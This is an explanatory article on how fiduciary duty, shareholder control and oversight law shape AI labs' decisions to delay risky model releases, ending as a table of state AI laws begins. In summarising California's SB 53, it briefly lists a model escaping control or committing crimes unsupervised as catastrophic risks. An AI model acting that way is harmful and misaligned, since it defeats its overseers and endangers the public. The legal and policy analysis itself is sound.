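# Fiduciary Duty, Shareholder Pressure and Safety Decisions at AI Companies

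## How a model release is decided and whom the deciders answer to

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable general AI models. Building these models costs billions of dollars, and much of that money comes from investors who expect a return. The labs test their models for dangers, such as the ability to help someone break into computer networks, and several have published policies under which they would hold back a model that proved too dangerous. Holding a model back costs money. Fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its stockholders, is a common reason to doubt that a lab would accept that cost. Whether the doubt is justified depends on who makes the release decision and who can sue them, remove them or cut off their funding.

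### Who decides what in a corporation

Stockholders own a corporation's shares but do not run the company. They elect the directors, usually once a year, and vote on rare large matters such as a merger or a change to the charter, the founding document that fixes the rights of each class of shares. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the election of ten directors, including the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, as the first item of business for the June 2026 meeting of Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind. Stockholders can also make their own proposals, but these usually only advise the board. Stockholders cannot use an ordinary vote to make the company release or withhold a model.

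The law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board of directors, which hires officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, to run it from day to day. The officers therefore decide whether to release a model, unless a company rule reserves that decision for the board. The board's strongest power over the officers is the power to dismiss them.

Some companies also have a controller, a person or group with enough votes to decide stockholder elections. Nasdaq, where Anthropic and SpaceX trade, formally classifies such companies as "controlled companies" and excuses them from some of its rules on independent directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), filed in preparation for selling shares to the public, each identify the company as a controlled company. A controller has no general right to overrule the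 directors on a single decision, but the directors know it can replace them.

Stockholders can also sue. When directors harm the corporation, the legal claim against them belongs to the corporation, so the directors at fault would normally be the ones deciding whether to sue. A derivative suit lets a stockholder sue on the corporation's behalf, with any damages going to the corporation rather than the stockholder. Before suing, the stockholder must either ask the board to bring the claim or persuade a judge that asking would be pointless because too many of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Many derivative suits end at this stage.

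The rules on who makes a company's decisions and whom they answer to come from the state where it is incorporated, wherever its offices are. Lawyers call this the internal affairs doctrine. Most large American companies chose Delaware, which has a long record of precedents and a specialised business court, the Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without juries. Anthropic has its offices in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation. So are OpenAI's for-profit company, Alphabet and Meta, the last two according to the cover pages of Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) and Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). Microsoft is a Washington corporation. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026, is a Texas corporation.

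A company can change its state of incorporation. SpaceX left Delaware in 2024, and early in 2025 Reuters reported, in Babu's *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware*, that Meta was considering the same move, though Meta was still a Delaware corporation in April 2026. The choice affects safety disputes because Texas has, since 2025, allowed a listed company to bar derivative suits by anyone who holds less than a set share of its stock, up to 3%. In a company worth $500 billion, 3% is $15 billion of stock, which few investors other than the largest funds could muster.

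### From testing to release

Dedicated staff test each new model for the harm it could do. Sharma (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that would help a cyberattacker. Staff then compare the results with the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards before release. A framework might require, for instance, that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon reliably refuse such requests, even when skilled users try to trick it. If the safeguards fall short, the staff recommend more work.

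According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI makes a nonbinding recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. A lab can release a model generally, limit it to a few selected customers, release it with some abilities blocked, or keep it from general use altogether.

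Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic do not routinely need the board's consent to release a model. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release, while Anthropic's framework requires approval from the board and an outside trust only when the case for release relies heavily on the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on such questions. A board can still intervene because it directs the company, but it has to learn of the problem in time, and it mostly hears what the officers bring to it.

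The people who test a model know the most about its dangers but cannot stop its release. The stockholders, who choose most boards, learn of the model when the company announces it, and may never learn that testers asked for more time. A chief executive can often delay a release by a month out of caution, or override the testers to release sooner, without any investor noticing.

### The four-month delay

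In a hypothetical case of this conflict, a company worth $500 billion has a new model ready and expects it to earn $1 billion a month. The safety reviewers want four more months of testing and repair. They estimate a 1% chance that immediate release would lead to a disaster costing the world $1 trillion. The company would bear $100 billion of that in damages, fines and lost business. The rest would fall on people who could not recover their losses, because they could not trace the harm to the company or because the courts would give them no claim.

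Waiting costs the company four months of earnings, or $4 billion. It also removes a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, an average loss of $1 billion, so the company is $3 billion worse off for waiting. The world avoids a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, an average loss of $10 billion that includes the company's $1 billion. Even if every dollar the company forgoes counts as a loss to the world, the world is $6 billion better off.

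Delay is worth it for the company only if the chance of disaster is above 4%, since 4% of $100 billion is the $4 billion that waiting costs. It is worth it for the world if the chance is above 0.4%. Between those two figures, delay is good for the world but bad for the company, and the reviewers' estimate of 1% is well inside that range. However, nobody can measure such a chance to within a factor of ten. An executive who believes the chance is 5% will sincerely call the delay good business, and one who believes it is 0.2% will call it a waste for everybody, so a disagreement about whose interests count can easily look like a disagreement about the odds.

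The company's expected loss depends on its liability as much as on the probability of disaster. If it had to pay for all the harm, it could lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, and its stockholders could lose at most their shares. At a 1% risk, that is an expected loss of $5 billion, which is more than the $4 billion cost of delay, so the company would wait out of self-interest alone. At that risk, waiting is in its interest once it expects to bear more than $400 billion of the harm.

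The example assumes that four months of work would remove the danger entirely. If the work only halved the danger, the world would save $5 billion at a cost of $4 billion, and the case for waiting would be weak. The example also treats the four months of earnings as lost for good, though some customers would buy later. But a rival's model may win some customers permanently, and the company's bills continue while it waits. Sharma suggests that a chief financial officer should work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash and pay before the board approves any launch.

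The sums are plausible for the industry. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or an average of $5.6 billion a month, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A $3 billion loss is only 0.6% of the example company's value, and many share prices move more than that on an ordinary day. The loss is hard to accept because every investor can see that $4 billion is missing from this year's accounts, while the $1 billion saved never appears in any accounts.

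### Three forces that could stop the delay

Suppose the chief executive sides with the reviewers and the board agrees. People who say that a company cannot afford such caution usually have legal duty in mind. An objecting stockholder could bring a derivative suit, arguing that the directors gave away $3 billion of the corporation's money to benefit strangers. A court would rule long after the model's release, so the law could affect the decision only through the directors' fear of a judgment and their lawyers' advice. That fear could also push the directors toward caution, because if they released at once and the disaster happened, stockholders might sue over the $100 billion and ask why the board ignored its own reviewers.

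Whoever holds the votes can remove directors for being too cautious or too reckless, without suing them or showing that they breached a legal duty. The strength of this pressure depends on who holds the votes, which varies widely among the leading AI companies.

| Company | Legal form | Controlling party, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes every director |
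| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board; the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the other seats |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Delaware corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 52% of the votes |
| Meta | Delaware corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than 61% of the votes |
| Microsoft | Washington corporation | None; many investors hold the shares, at one vote each |
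| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Texas corporation | Elon Musk, through shares with ten votes each that elect a majority of the board |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected and a stated public benefit. The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from stockholder proposals for one vote per share, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* (PRI is an international network of investors). Neither founder group is likely to lose its majority soon. Meta announced a split into nonvoting shares in October 2026 to raise capital (Riley, *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*, 2026). Because the new shares carry no votes, they do not reduce Zuckerberg's majority. Musk held 85.1% of the votes at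 SpaceX before the company's listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) imply that the shares with ten votes each still carried about 87% of all votes in October.

Outside investors who wanted the model released could vote the directors out at Microsoft, but not at the other five companies. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, one or two people would largely decide whether the four-month delay stood. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the decision would rest largely with a body whose purpose is to put the mission first.

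Investors and employees can influence a lab without votes or courts because it depends on them for money and labor. A lab that must raise more capital next year has to care what investors think this year, whatever its charter provides. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. Yet both supply the company with computing power, and it could hardly do without them. Employees also have leverage, since much of their pay is in shares and rivals would hire them within days.

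The financial pressure to release a model depends on the company's balance sheet. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand at Anthropic, so a delay that cost $4 billion would use about 3% of it. But the same filing shows commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions. Axios reported in May 2026 that one contract alone, for computing power from SpaceX, cost Anthropic $1.25 billion a month. Four months of that is $5 billion, payable whether or not a new model is on sale. A company in this position can easily survive one delay, but it would struggle if a reputation for delays made lenders and investors doubt that revenue would arrive in time to pay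 for the computers.

Investors and staff have already forced a board to reverse a decision it had the legal power and the votes to make. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, whom no investor could remove, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, with most of the staff in revolt and investors pressing hard for his return, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns.

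## Fiduciary duty in an ordinary company

Alphabet and Meta are ordinary Delaware corporations. Their charters don't commit them to a public mission, and most of their investors bought shares to make money. If the directors of such a company approved the four-month delay, a stockholder could sue them for breach of fiduciary duty. Many people assume that the stockholder would win. Even if they are wrong, directors who share this assumption may release the model without the delay.

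### What directors owe

The duty of care governs how directors reach a decision. They must gather the important information that is reasonably available and consider it before they vote. Delaware courts find a breach only when directors were grossly negligent, which is close to reckless, so a mistake alone is not enough. In the best-known breach, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the agreement. *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court* (Thompson, 2025) lists the ruling among six from 1983 to 1986 that changed the state's corporate law very quickly.

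The duty of loyalty governs whose interests directors serve. A director who owned shares in a rival lab and voted for the delay to help that lab would breach this duty. Delaware courts treat good faith as part of loyalty. Directors must honestly try to serve the corporation, and those who knowingly ignore a duty or deliberately pursue some other purpose act in bad faith.

Under the business judgment rule, as Moore (1986) restated it in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings*, courts presume that directors met these duties, meaning that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was best for the company. Unless a stockholder brings evidence against one of those elements, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise and will overturn it only as waste, which plaintiffs almost never prove. Waste means a deal so one-sided that no sensible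 businessperson could think the company received fair value.

The usual defence of this deference is that stockholders want directors to take risks. The NYU Journal of Law & Business's *Foreword* (2023) traces the standard version of this argument to William Allen's 1996 opinion in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods*. Directors receive only a small share of the gain from a risky decision, so if they also had to pay for the failures, they would avoid risky decisions. A director who had to cover even a tenth of 1% of a $3 billion loss would owe $3 million, several times what most boards pay in a year. Hamermesh and Strine's *Fiduciary Principles and Delaware Corporation Law* (2017) describes a system that leaves directors free to take chances and make mistakes but becomes strict when judges suspect a conflict of interest. Will (2026), a judge on the Court of Chancery, calls the business judgment rule the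 "load-bearing wall" of corporate governance.

Van Gorkom alarmed directors and their insurers, and in 1986 the Delaware legislature let companies add further protection. Under section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a charter may free directors and officers from paying damages for carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit, and it cannot protect an officer in a derivative suit. The last exception matters at an AI lab because the chief executive is an officer and usually decides on releases. In a derivative suit over a grossly careless decision, the chief executive might owe large damages even though the directors, under such a clause, would owe none.

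### The argument against delay

The argument that the law forbids caution has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Directors must maximise the company's profit.
2. Holding back a finished model for safety reduces profit.
3. Therefore directors may not hold it back.

People often state the opening premise as settled fact. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, writes that a traditional for-profit corporation has a single aim, the profit of its stockholders. But the argument works only if "profit" means the same thing in both premises. If it means this year's earnings, the delay plainly reduces it, but no Delaware court requires directors to maximise this year's earnings. If it means the company's long-term value, case law strongly supports the duty, but whether the delay reduces that value is a matter of judgment.

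### What the courts held

The case usually cited for a duty to maximise profit is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company and in practice chose its directors, while the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. In the year to July 1916 the company earned about $60 million, and it held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Ford then stopped the special dividends, which had come to $41 million since 1911, and kept only a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. He planned to double the factory and build a smelter. He also cut the price of the car from $440 to $360, although the company could have sold every car it made at the old price. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. The Dodges sued to force a dividend and stop the expansion.

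The court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change the end. It upheld an order to pay a special dividend of about $19 million from cash that the company did not need for its plans and that Henry Ford would not share. However, it refused to stop the expansion, reasoning that judges "are not business experts" and that companies must often plan for a long future. It also left the price cut alone, though it estimated that the cut would cost at least $48 million in a year, or four-fifths of the previous year's profit. The price cut is the part of Ford's plan that most resembles a safety delay, because it gave up revenue for reasons that mixed public spirit with business.

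The legal weight of the famous sentence is disputed. Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark, and Financial History (2022) denies that the decision made profit maximisation the directors' guide. The court could have ordered the dividend under an older rule against arbitrarily hoarding profits, which it quoted at length. But it did use the principle in that sentence to reject the argument by Ford's lawyers that a director's motives are irrelevant. As a Michigan ruling, the decision does not bind Delaware judges.

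Ninety-one years later a Delaware judge reached a similar principle in a case about Craigslist, the classified advertising site. Craigslist ran nearly all its advertisements free and charged only for job listings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, held most of the shares. The auction company eBay held 28.4%, for which it had paid $32 million in 2004, including $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, the two men used their control of the board to adopt three measures on a single day:

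- They staggered the election of directors, so that eBay could no longer elect one on its own.
- They offered new shares on terms that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%.
- They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which kept eBay from selling its whole stake as one block.

They defended the pill as a way to preserve Craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay.

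In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) cancelled craigslist's poison pill and share issue. He reasoned that because Newmark and Buckmaster had formed a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they could not defend a policy that openly refused to maximise the company's value for its stockholders.

The outcome for each measure depended on the standard that Chandler applied. A poison pill is a defence against unwanted buyers, and Delaware requires directors to prove that such defences are reasonable. Newmark and Buckmaster received shares in the new issue themselves, so they had to prove that it was entirely fair. They failed both tests. Chandler reviewed the staggered board under the business judgment rule and upheld it, although the same two men had adopted it on the same day as the other measures. Courts would normally also apply that rule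 to a decision about when to release a product. Under the rule, Chandler wrote, a court will not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture ultimately helps stockholders. He let Craigslist keep giving its advertisements away. Newmark and Buckmaster had hardly tried to show that this was good business, so Chandler himself outlined the argument that free listings attract the people brokers and employers pay to reach.

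*Revlon* concerned a company that was up for sale. In 1985 Pantry Pride, a company run by Ronald Perelman, made a series of rising bids for Revlon, the cosmetics maker, whose board preferred an investment firm called Forstmann Little. The board promised to negotiate with nobody else and gave Forstmann an option to buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than their estimated value if another bidder acquired 40% of the shares. The board did this partly to protect investors who held Revlon's notes, a form of debt. The notes had lost value, and their holders were threatening to sue.

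Moore, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, upheld an order blocking the deal's protections. Once the break-up of the company was inevitable, the directors had become auctioneers, whose job was to get stockholders the best price. Before that point, a board may consider other groups if doing so has some rationally related benefit for stockholders. The Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025) treats the decision as focused only on profit, which overlooks that allowance. Delaware did not respond with a constituency statute, but the report counts 32 other states that did. These laws permit directors to weigh the interests of employees, customers and others.

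### Strine against Stout

Leo Strine, Delaware's chief justice from 2014 to 2019, argues that directors of an ordinary corporation must treat stockholders' welfare as the goal and everyone else's as a means to it, a view called shareholder primacy. In a 2015 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Dangers of Denial*, he based this conclusion on Delaware's statute, which lets only stockholders elect directors, vote on mergers and bring derivative suits. He returned to the subject in *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II* (Strine, 2017). Strine does not think this arrangement protects the public well, but he worries that people who pretend directors are free to serve everyone will neglect the laws that would actually protect workers and the environment. Miller (2023) traces the view back to an 1855 ruling of the United States Supreme Court and English cases of 1864 and 1876 that let directors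 favour customers or employees only as a means of benefiting stockholders.

Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, attacked this view in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) and in a later book, *The Shareholder Value Myth*. She argued that the passage in *Dodge* was a side remark in a dispute between a majority owner and minority shareholders, that later Delaware courts had rarely relied on it, and that the business judgment rule left no enforceable duty to maximise anything. The wording of Delaware's statute supports her argument, because it lets people form a corporation for "any lawful business or purposes", and most charters repeat that phrase without mentioning profit.

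Strine has the stronger case about what Delaware judges believe the duty is. Chandler's decision came two years after Stout's article and used the principle to decide a dispute, and Will wrote in 2026 that directors must create value for stockholders within the law. But Stout is more persuasive about enforcement. Strine accepts that the business judgment rule gives directors wide room, and the court in *eBay* enforced the principle only where the directors had to justify themselves. The disagreement would therefore rarely change the result of a suit over a product decision. It matters more to conscientious directors, who want to know what they should aim for even when no judge will review their choices.

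### Whether caution costs the company money

Lawyers who defend companies also describe the duty in terms of long-term value. Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024) uses that phrase to explain a case the firm won for Meta. In that case, Laster (2024) held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, whatever else the stockholders own. Whether a delay reduces long-term value depends on effects that would not appear in the company's accounts for the year.

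In the worked example, the delay's $3 billion cost to the company depends heavily on the assumptions. If three-quarters of the customers bought four months later, the lost earnings would fall from $4 billion to $1 billion and the company would break even. A better reputation could also offset the $3 billion. If the extra testing won over cautious buyers such as banks and hospitals and raised the model's earnings by 5%, the company would earn an extra $50 million a month, or $3 billion over five years.

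Liability and regulation could also raise the company's loss in a disaster well above the $100 billion assumed in the example. Courts might make it pay for more of the harm, and a government might respond to a catastrophe by shutting down all its models. If the company expected to lose more than $400 billion in a disaster, waiting would be worth the cost even at a 1% risk.

These effects are hard to measure, and a determined board could use them to justify almost any act of generosity. Some delays do cost the company money. Extra testing does not improve its reputation if customers never hear of it, and preventing harm does not reduce its liability if victims could never trace that harm to the model. The board can still delay in such cases, but it is relying more on judges' reluctance to second-guess it than on its business case.

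### A lawsuit over the four-month delay

Suppose the directors of the $500 billion company read the safety reviewers' report and the finance department's estimate, and vote to wait. The minutes record that a disaster could cost the company $100 billion, that the true risk may be well above the reviewers' 1%, and that large customers will pay more for a model they trust. A stockholder brings a derivative suit for the forgone $3 billion.

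The case would probably end before a judge considered whether the delay was sensible, because the stockholder would first have to show that the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), that means showing that at least half the directors gained personally from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or lack independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. Nobody on this board gained from waiting. If the charter has a section 102(b)(7) clause, carelessness cannot make the directors liable, so proof of a careless meeting would not help the stockholder. The clause does not protect the chief executive, but a suit against the chief executive would face the same test, because the board also decides whether the company sues its officers.

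If the case did go forward, the business judgment rule would protect the decision. The directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and gave a rational reason connected to the company's value. They also did not waste the company's money, because it received four months of testing and a lower chance of a $100 billion loss. The stockholder might argue that a 1% risk did not justify the expense, but that is a business disagreement, and the rule keeps judges from deciding those. A court also seems very unlikely to order a company to release a model that its own reviewers consider unsafe.

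The stockholder would have a better chance of winning with evidence that the board had a hidden motive. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because the judge concluded that they resented eBay's competition and had punished it while claiming to defend craigslist's culture. A board that cited safety in order to harm a partner it disliked, or to give a favoured rival time to catch up, would risk losing for the same reason.

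### When the law does bind the directors

Now suppose the minutes instead record that the delay will leave the company $3 billion poorer and bring stockholders no benefit, and that the board accepts the loss to protect the public. The decision and its cost are the same, but the directors have stated in writing that they were not trying to serve the corporation. In its 2006 ruling on the Walt Disney Company, the Delaware Supreme Court listed deliberately acting for a purpose other than the corporation's best interests as an example of bad faith. The admission could therefore defeat the presumption in the directors' favour and remove the protection of the charter clause. It would also give the stockholder a good argument for suing without the board's consent, because the directors would face a real threat of liability.

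It is less clear what a judge would do next. In *eBay*, Chandler struck down two of the directors' measures but did not order them to pay damages, and a court might hesitate to bankrupt people for trying to prevent a catastrophe. The directors could also compare the delay to a charitable gift, which Delaware law allows, but judges expect gifts to be reasonable in size. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), the Court of Chancery approved a gift of $528,000, using the federal limit on deductions for such gifts, then 5% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. The delay would give up $3 billion, a quarter of what the new model would earn in a year.

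Directors need not hide their concern for other people, because judges accept mixed motives. In *Dodge*, the court had no doubt that altruism had influenced Ford's policy, and still let him expand. Directors also need not prove that the company will benefit, only believe it honestly and have some rational basis for the belief. But inventing a business reason would itself be bad faith, and emails can expose it. The law is therefore hardest on a candid board that is certain of its numbers. Directors convinced that the risk is exactly 1%, and that testing brings no other advantage, could not honestly write the safer version of the minutes. Real boards are seldom so certain, which gives them more room to find a business reason they honestly believe.

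Selling the company for cash takes away most of that room. Terrell (2024), in *Revlon in Review*, writes that the duty to seek the highest price arises when a company is for sale or its break-up is inevitable. Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022, updated June 2026) states that directors should take reasonable steps to get the best price available. Suppose one bidder offers $510 billion in cash and intends to release the model at once, while another offers $505 billion and promises to finish the testing. If both bids are equally likely to go through, the directors must take the $510 billion. They cannot use long-term value to justify the lower bid, because their stockholders will have no stake in the company after the sale, and any disaster would harm the buyer and the public. Miller finds the same reasoning in an 1883 English case, which allowed a business to be kind to its employees while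 it was running but not while it was winding up.

A board can usually avoid the *Revlon* duty to get the highest price by declining to sell. The duty also generally does not apply when stockholders receive shares in a widely held buyer instead of cash, since they keep a stake in the combined company. Nobody is likely to buy Alphabet or Meta for cash. The duty is a more realistic threat to a smaller lab that is running out of money, whose directors might have to hand an unfinished safety programme to the highest bidder.

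### What executives believe the law requires

The law lets the board of an ordinary company that is not for sale choose the four-month delay if it informs itself and has an honest business reason. Popular accounts make the law sound stricter. Washington Monthly's *Corporate Law's Original Sin* (2015) presents *Dodge* as an iconic statement that corporations have no obligations beyond profit. Judges can add to this impression. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) criticizes the broad wording of Laster's opinion for casting doubt on boards' freedom to limit harm to outsiders, when the case was about whether they are obliged to.

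An executive who mistakes the harsher version for the law may never propose a delay to the board. One who knows better may still find it convenient, because "our duty to stockholders" sounds like a more respectable reason for an early release than a bonus or a race with a competitor. Lawyers who understand the rules will more often advise on how to explain a delay than forbid it, but their advice can still bias the decision. If the minutes cover only risks to the company, directors may come to weigh only those risks and overlook the harm to other people, which is nine-tenths of the total in the example.

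The same deference protects a board that chooses not to wait. Directors who read the reviewers' report and released the model the next day could cite lost customers and a competitor's launch as their reasons. If the disaster then happened, stockholders suing over the $100 billion would face the same presumption, except in the narrow case where directors had ignored warnings of serious danger.

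## The duty to oversee serious risks

The oversight duty requires directors to set up a system for monitoring serious risks and to respond to its warnings. Stockholders who lose money when a company's product causes a disaster can sometimes avoid the business judgment rule by suing for breach of this duty. Delaware judges have kept the duty narrow. Whether it covers a model release may depend on statutes that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025.

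### Two ways to breach the duty

Caremark International, a health-care company, paid about $250 million in fines and repayments after federal prosecutors charged it with paying doctors to refer patients. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, but agreed to a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. In 1996 William Allen, who headed the Court of Chancery, approved the settlement because he thought the stockholders would probably lose. He added that directors must try in good faith to ensure that reports of lawbreaking reach them, which lawyers call the Caremark duty.

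The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in penalties after its staff failed to report customers' suspicious transactions. Directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They make no attempt to set up a reporting system.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

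Matera explains in *Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) that liability depends on bad faith. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reasonable oversight system, even though that system failed. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) notes that directors are not liable simply because a disaster happened while they were in charge. However, the court treated the oversight duty as part of the duty of loyalty, so the charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness does not cover breaches of it. Stockholders seldom win such a claim, but the damages could bankrupt a director who lost.

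### Contaminated ice cream and the 737 MAX

Judges dismissed most oversight suits at an early stage until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. Bacteria in its products killed three customers. The company recalled everything it sold, closed its factories for months and survived on emergency financing that sharply diluted existing stockholders (Mondaq, 2019). According to the complaint, inspectors and the company's own tests had found problems for years. Yet the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject and did not require managers to report contamination.

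Blue Bell replied that it followed government food rules and that managers kept the board informed about general operations. Strine, writing for a unanimous court, held that this was not enough because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream company, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. The court let the suit go ahead, and the defendants later settled for $60 million. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses that the facts were unusual and repeats Allen's remark that oversight liability may be the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

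Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same reasoning to an aircraft maker. Two 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months of each other after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The judge, Morgan Zurn, found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. After the first crash, the directors treated the accident largely as a public relations problem and did not investigate whether the aircraft was safe. According to JD Supra, the stockholders also alleged that the board had focused on rapid production.

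Boeing's directors settled a derivative lawsuit over the 737 Max crashes for $237.5 million, and insurers paid all of it, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022) reports that the crashes killed 346 people and cost the company about $22.5 billion. The company therefore recovered about 1% of its loss. Even a record settlement may do little to deter directors who expect their insurers to pay.

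The directors of an AI lab would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's if they heard about revenue and launch dates at every meeting but received no regular reports on dangerous capabilities. A lab can avoid this fairly easily by making a board committee responsible for overseeing these risks, scheduling reports from the people who test its models, and keeping minutes of the discussion.

### What officers must report

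Officers decide most model releases, but it was unclear whether they owed the oversight duty until January 2023, when Laster ruled in a case about McDonald's that they did. He reasoned that officers must watch for red flags in their own area and report them upward. McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties* describes the defendant, David Fairhurst, as the executive whose job was to provide a safe and respectful workplace. Stockholders alleged that he had ignored widespread sexual harassment and committed some himself. Morris James traces the ruling to a 2009 decision that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors.

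Five weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, as Goodwin (2023) reports. The directors had known about the harassment but had responded to it, and directors do not breach the duty merely because their response falls short. At an AI lab, an executive who kept an alarming test result from the board would be at greater risk of liability than directors who received the result and ordered more work that proved inadequate.

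### The limit at ordinary business risk

Directors must make a good-faith effort to keep the company within the law, above all on safety rules central to its business. They don't have to avoid risks that are merely unwise. Citigroup lost tens of billions of dollars when the market for risky home loans collapsed, and its stockholders sued the directors for ignoring the warning signs. In 2009 Chandler, who later decided the craigslist case, dismissed the oversight claim. The warnings pointed to a bad market, not wrongdoing, and he thought that holding directors liable for misjudging them would let judges review ordinary business decisions.

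A 2022 case about the software company SolarWinds is closer to the situation of AI companies. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that SolarWinds sent to thousands of customers. Sam Glasscock, a judge on the Court of Chancery, accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company. He still dismissed the suit, because the stockholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law, and because how much to spend on protection from criminals was a business decision. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed federal safety rules, but Congress has passed no comparable rules for the release of AI models.

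Some commentators think the duty applies anyway. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that Delaware law makes up for the lack of an AI statute once a company relies on AI to manage its material risks. Bafus, Bell and Grasso's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) warns that directors may be personally liable for sustained oversight failures where AI is a mission-critical risk. The cases support these commentators when a board has no monitoring at all, but give much less support to a suit against directors who read a warning, discussed it and accepted the risk.

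### State laws that make a safety framework binding

Directors have no such freedom when the risk is that the company will break the law. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, where a coal mine explosion had killed 29 people, Strine wrote that directors may not seek profit through deliberate lawbreaking and cannot defend it as a good bargain for stockholders.

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) creates this kind of legal obligation for AI labs. Since January 2026, developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework and "comply with" it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing crimes unsupervised, or escaping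 control. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the framework. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this but shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
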